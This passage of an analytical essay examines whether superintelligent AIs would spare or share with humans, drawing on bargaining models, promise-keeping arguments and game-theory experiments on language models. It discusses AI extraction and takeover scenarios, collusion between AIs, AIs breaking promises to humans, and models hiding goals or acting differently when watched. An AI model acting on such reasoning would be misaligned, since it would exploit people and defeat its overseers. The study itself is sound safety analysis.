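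One possibility is competition. If several superintelligences each control a territory, people who lose everything to one of them can move some of their production to another. Let S be what the local AI gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each period by taking only part, and s what it gets each period after people have fled. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a unit it will receive next period. It will take only part if

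δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI restrains itself when δ is at least 0.5. If moving is harder and s is 50, δ must be at least 0.8.

A second possibility is that a single AI rules everyone and people have nowhere else to go. The same condition applies, but s is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson describes the AI's restraint as taxation, though people get nothing in return. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

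In Thompson's third case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. The AI may then pay them in advance to produce more. It does so if βE is at least I, where E is the value of the trade, I is what the AI gets by ignoring people, and β measures how patiently it waits for delivery. Thompson adapts this case from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

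Thompson's first case requires rival superintelligences, and a value handshake ends the rivalry by merging two AIs into one successor. Thompson mentions collusion between superintelligences as one reason people might be unable to flee, and such a merger is complete collusion. A merger between A and B could therefore move humans from his first case to his second.

The third case holds only if the AI can take whatever people have but cannot force them to work. A real predator might threaten anyone who refused. It could also take back an advance payment after the zinc arrived, unless it had paid with knowledge that people would keep, such as a vaccine formula.

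The AI's patience helps people only if the AI cannot replace them. Suppose the AI gets 60 units a period by taxing people. It could instead clear them away, get nothing for one period while it builds machines, and then get 65 units a period. If its discount factor δ were above about 0.92, it would choose the machines, and the patience that Thompson relies on would cause people to lose everything.

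Thompson's model concerns survival more than justice. People who pay the tax are better off than people who lose everything, but worse off than if the AI had left them alone. Gauthier's proviso would rule this out as a starting point, just as it rules out Big's beatings of Little. Thompson says the same reasoning covers slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increased what it could extract. Barry's objection about domination applies directly here.

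### Whether an AI would keep its promises

Salib and Goldstein rely on courts and future trade, and Thompson relies mostly on future output. Some people hope for a simpler bargain, in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to give them part of the universe. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans should not make this deal.

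The page gives two reasons to doubt that an AI would keep a promise to humans. First, the AI probably would not value promises for their own sake, because human honour is an accident of evolution. Our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a habit of cheating only when it was safe. Training an AI is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Second, a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to keep its promise, since humans could not punish it. The page's example is the European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

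The AI might still want to bind itself beforehand. Suppose a reckless developer is two months from building a rival that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The first AI would gain from a deal that humans could trust. But humans cannot tell an AI that has bound itself from one that is lying or mistaken about what it will do later. The page compares humans to a buyer considering paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to run, and the seller's assurances don't help the buyer estimate that likelihood.

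An AI might therefore keep its word only to those who can check that it will. Carlsmith raised a similar possibility about Gauthier's agents, who might exploit only the gullible. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the page, designed FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, so they are less fragile than programs that require matching code. The page predicts that superintelligences will manage something similar, or build a trusted third AI together, much as Dai proposed. Humans could not take part because they cannot read an AI's mind well enough.

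Even if H had something to offer, it could therefore trade safely only if the others delivered first or if a court or continuing benefit made them deliver. A and B, by contrast, could trust each other to deliver later.

This argument is a weaker objection to Salib and Goldstein than it may seem, because they also think a promise not to attack is worthless. They expect AIs to keep small contracts as long as the AIs profit from trade and would lose much by going to war. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about AIs so powerful that neither condition holds. The main disagreement is over how long AIs would stay below that level. Contracts could help an AI pass it, because the AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them broad rights to privacy or to copy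 themselves.

If Anyone Builds It nevertheless tells people to keep their promises to AIs, even AIs that are not conscious, because agents owe each other fair dealing. This is close to justice as reciprocity. The page does not expect a superintelligence to share this view, but one that did would owe something to humans who had dealt with it fairly, though perhaps not to animals that could not make deals.

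### When human output is worth nothing

Humans and AIs can continue to trade even if AIs are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she hires Betty. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, because she gives up less to do them. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more.

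But Alice cannot increase her income by taking Betty's food, whereas an AI short of energy needs what humans use up. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would do better to let humans starve. In the running example, H needs 2 units to live. If A and B can take those units without losing anything, they have a self-interested reason to keep H alive only if H's work is worth more than 2 units to them, which comparative advantage does not guarantee.

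If human work is worth nothing at all, the arrangements fail in different ways.

| Arrangement | What happens when human output is worth nothing |
|---|---|
| Contract rights | AIs may still buy resources from humans, but trade ends once they have bought what they want |
| Flight to a rival | The rival gains nothing by attracting people |
| Taxation by one AI | There is no future income for restraint to protect |
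| Payment in advance | The AI has nothing to buy, so it ignores people or takes what they live on |

Thompson's formula gives the same result for flight and taxation. When future output is worthless, T and s are both zero, so the AI would restrain itself only if δ were at least 1, and δ is always below 1. Thompson suggests that people could still pay a self-sufficient AI to harm them less, but such an AI may want nothing they have.

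Even if AIs had no use for human work, humans might still be able to make an attack harmful to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt AIs more than people. The system would give humans the kind of threat advantage that Rawls rejected as a basis for justice, though here the weaker side would be using it to survive. The threat would work only until the AIs could disable the system or do without the chips.

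A party that can neither contribute nor threaten is then in the position that critics of mutual advantage have described since Buchanan.

### Protection through a patron

H can still gain a share if A or B cares about it. If A does, it bargains for H's welfare as one of its own aims, and H does not have to offer anything or know about the talks. An AI that humans have successfully built to serve them would be a patron in this sense.

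The patron's weight matters because the successor counts A's concern for H as part of A's utility. If A's weight is 0.6 and A devotes a tenth of its concern to H, H's welfare has a weight of 0.06 in the successor's objective. With logarithmic utility, H gets 6 of the 100 units. If A's weight were 0.1, H would get only 1 unit, less than it needs to live well.

When every unit counts equally, A's concern for H must pass a threshold before H receives anything. The successor gives a unit to H only if this adds more to the weighted total than giving it to A's or B's own aim.

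| A's weight | H's units with logarithmic utility | How highly A must value a unit for H if every unit counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | More than a unit for A's own aim |
| 0.4 | 4 | More than 1.5 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1 | More than 9 times as much |

A merger can also help H if both parents care about it a little. Suppose A and B have equal weights, and each values a unit for H at 0.6 of a unit for its own aim. Neither alone would give up a unit for its own aim to provide one for H. But the successor counts both parents' concern for H, so a unit for H adds 0.6 to its total (0.5 × 0.6 from each parent), while a unit for either parent's own aim adds only 0.5. The successor would therefore provide for H.

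Caring about H can also weaken the patron. Suppose A and B start from peaceful separation, H already has what it needs, and A values H's survival at 10 units. If B can commit to destroying H unless they reach a deal, A's fallback is worth 10 units less. Nash's rule then moves the division between A and B from 50-50 to 45-55. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3's wish to avoid a deadly war weakens its position in the same way. Gauthier's proviso would presumably exclude B's threat, but bargainers who ignored the proviso would have a reason to threaten those the other side cares about.

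A and B still set their terms by mutual advantage, and H receives a benefit without having a claim to it. If A's preferences changed before the merger, H would have nothing to appeal to. An AI with Barry's motive would instead provide for H because H could reasonably reject getting nothing. But in a power-weighted merger, this AI's sense of justice would be weighted like any other preference. At a weight of 0.1, it might secure no more for H than mild affection would at a weight of 0.6.

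### Sharing with someone who cannot refuse

Economists have used two simple games to study how much people share, which together help separate caution from other motives. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In a dictator game, the first player decides the division alone, and, as *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) points out, the recipient has no way to retaliate.

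A selfish player would give nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. The same player might offer much more in the ultimatum game if it expected the recipient to refuse a low offer, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that people often do. The difference between what someone offers in the two games therefore indicates how much their sharing depends on the recipient's power to refuse. B resembles the recipient in the ultimatum game, and H resembles the recipient in the dictator game.

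*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites an average human offer of 40% in the ultimatum game, from 37 studies in different cultures. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gift of about 28% in the dictator game. Recipients who cannot reject the split are therefore still offered about 70% as much as recipients who can, though the comparison is approximate because the averages come from separate collections of experiments.

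People in these experiments give more than Gauthier's self-interested bargainers, who would give the recipient nothing. But a gift of 28% is well below the equal split that an impartial arbitrator would probably recommend when neither player had earned the money. It may not show much concern for the recipient either. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* attributes such gifts to the discomfort of breaking a social norm of equal division, which is greater for people more inclined to follow rules. If that is right, H's share would depend on whether the norm applied to H.

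### Language models in the same games

Language models can be at least as generous as people. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, to divide 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. It gave away 46.4% on average. Changing one word in the prompt to describe the model as generous raised this to 49.1%, and describing it as selfish lowered it to 22.1%.

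Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between generous and selfish prompts. They kept the generous prompt but gave some of these features the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the features most active in step-by-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a similar number of features linked to quick, intuitive tasks.

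They also found a way to make the model more generous or more selfish without telling it to be either. The generous push moved its gifts towards an equal split, and the selfish push moved them towards nothing. The same method also changed its offers in the ultimatum game. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money and hopes to get some back, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. The generous push raised this to 43.2%, and the selfish push reduced it to 2.8%. Whatever produces the model's generosity therefore affects more than one game, but someone with access to the model can turn it up or down.

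Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while the newest OpenAI models in the study offered less. Llama gave a similar share to a recipient who could not refuse, but these figures come from different models, so comparing them does not show how the power to refuse affects offers.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma is a better test because it shows how the same model behaves when its partner can punish it and when its partner can't. Affonso's models played ten rounds and knew when the game would end. A player who cheated risked retaliation in every round except the last.

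| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9, so its cooperation seems to have depended entirely on what the other player could do next. More than half of Claude's cooperation remained in round 10, after which the other player could no longer retaliate. People usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for itself, but it may also just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The other player still has a choice to make in round 10, so it is not quite as weak as the recipient in a dictator game.

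These dispositions change quickly. Cooperation rates fell in OpenAI's smaller models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose in Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The next version of a cooperative model may therefore not be cooperative, and we cannot extend either trend to a superintelligence.

The models also had nothing to lose in these games. A paperclip maximiser that gives away metal ends up with fewer paperclips, but there is no sign that Llama had any use for the 100 units it divided. When told to be selfish, it gave away 22.1%, which looks more like imitating a selfish person than making a sacrifice. The games are also famous, so the models may have learned how people play them from descriptions of the human experiments. *Sparks of Rationality* suggested this explanation for its finding that most models, like people,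 rejected unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust.

Even real generosity in today's models might not last. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals because training has taught them to talk like honourable humans, but it predicts that this will fail as they become superintelligent. The experiments cannot test that prediction.

A dictator game also removes only the recipient's power. The developer can still retrain the model or switch it off, and Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models hid their goals during safety tests. A model might share with a helpless recipient because it expects its developer to be watching. To learn how a model would treat H when it was free from punishment, researchers would have to give it that freedom or convince it that it was free.
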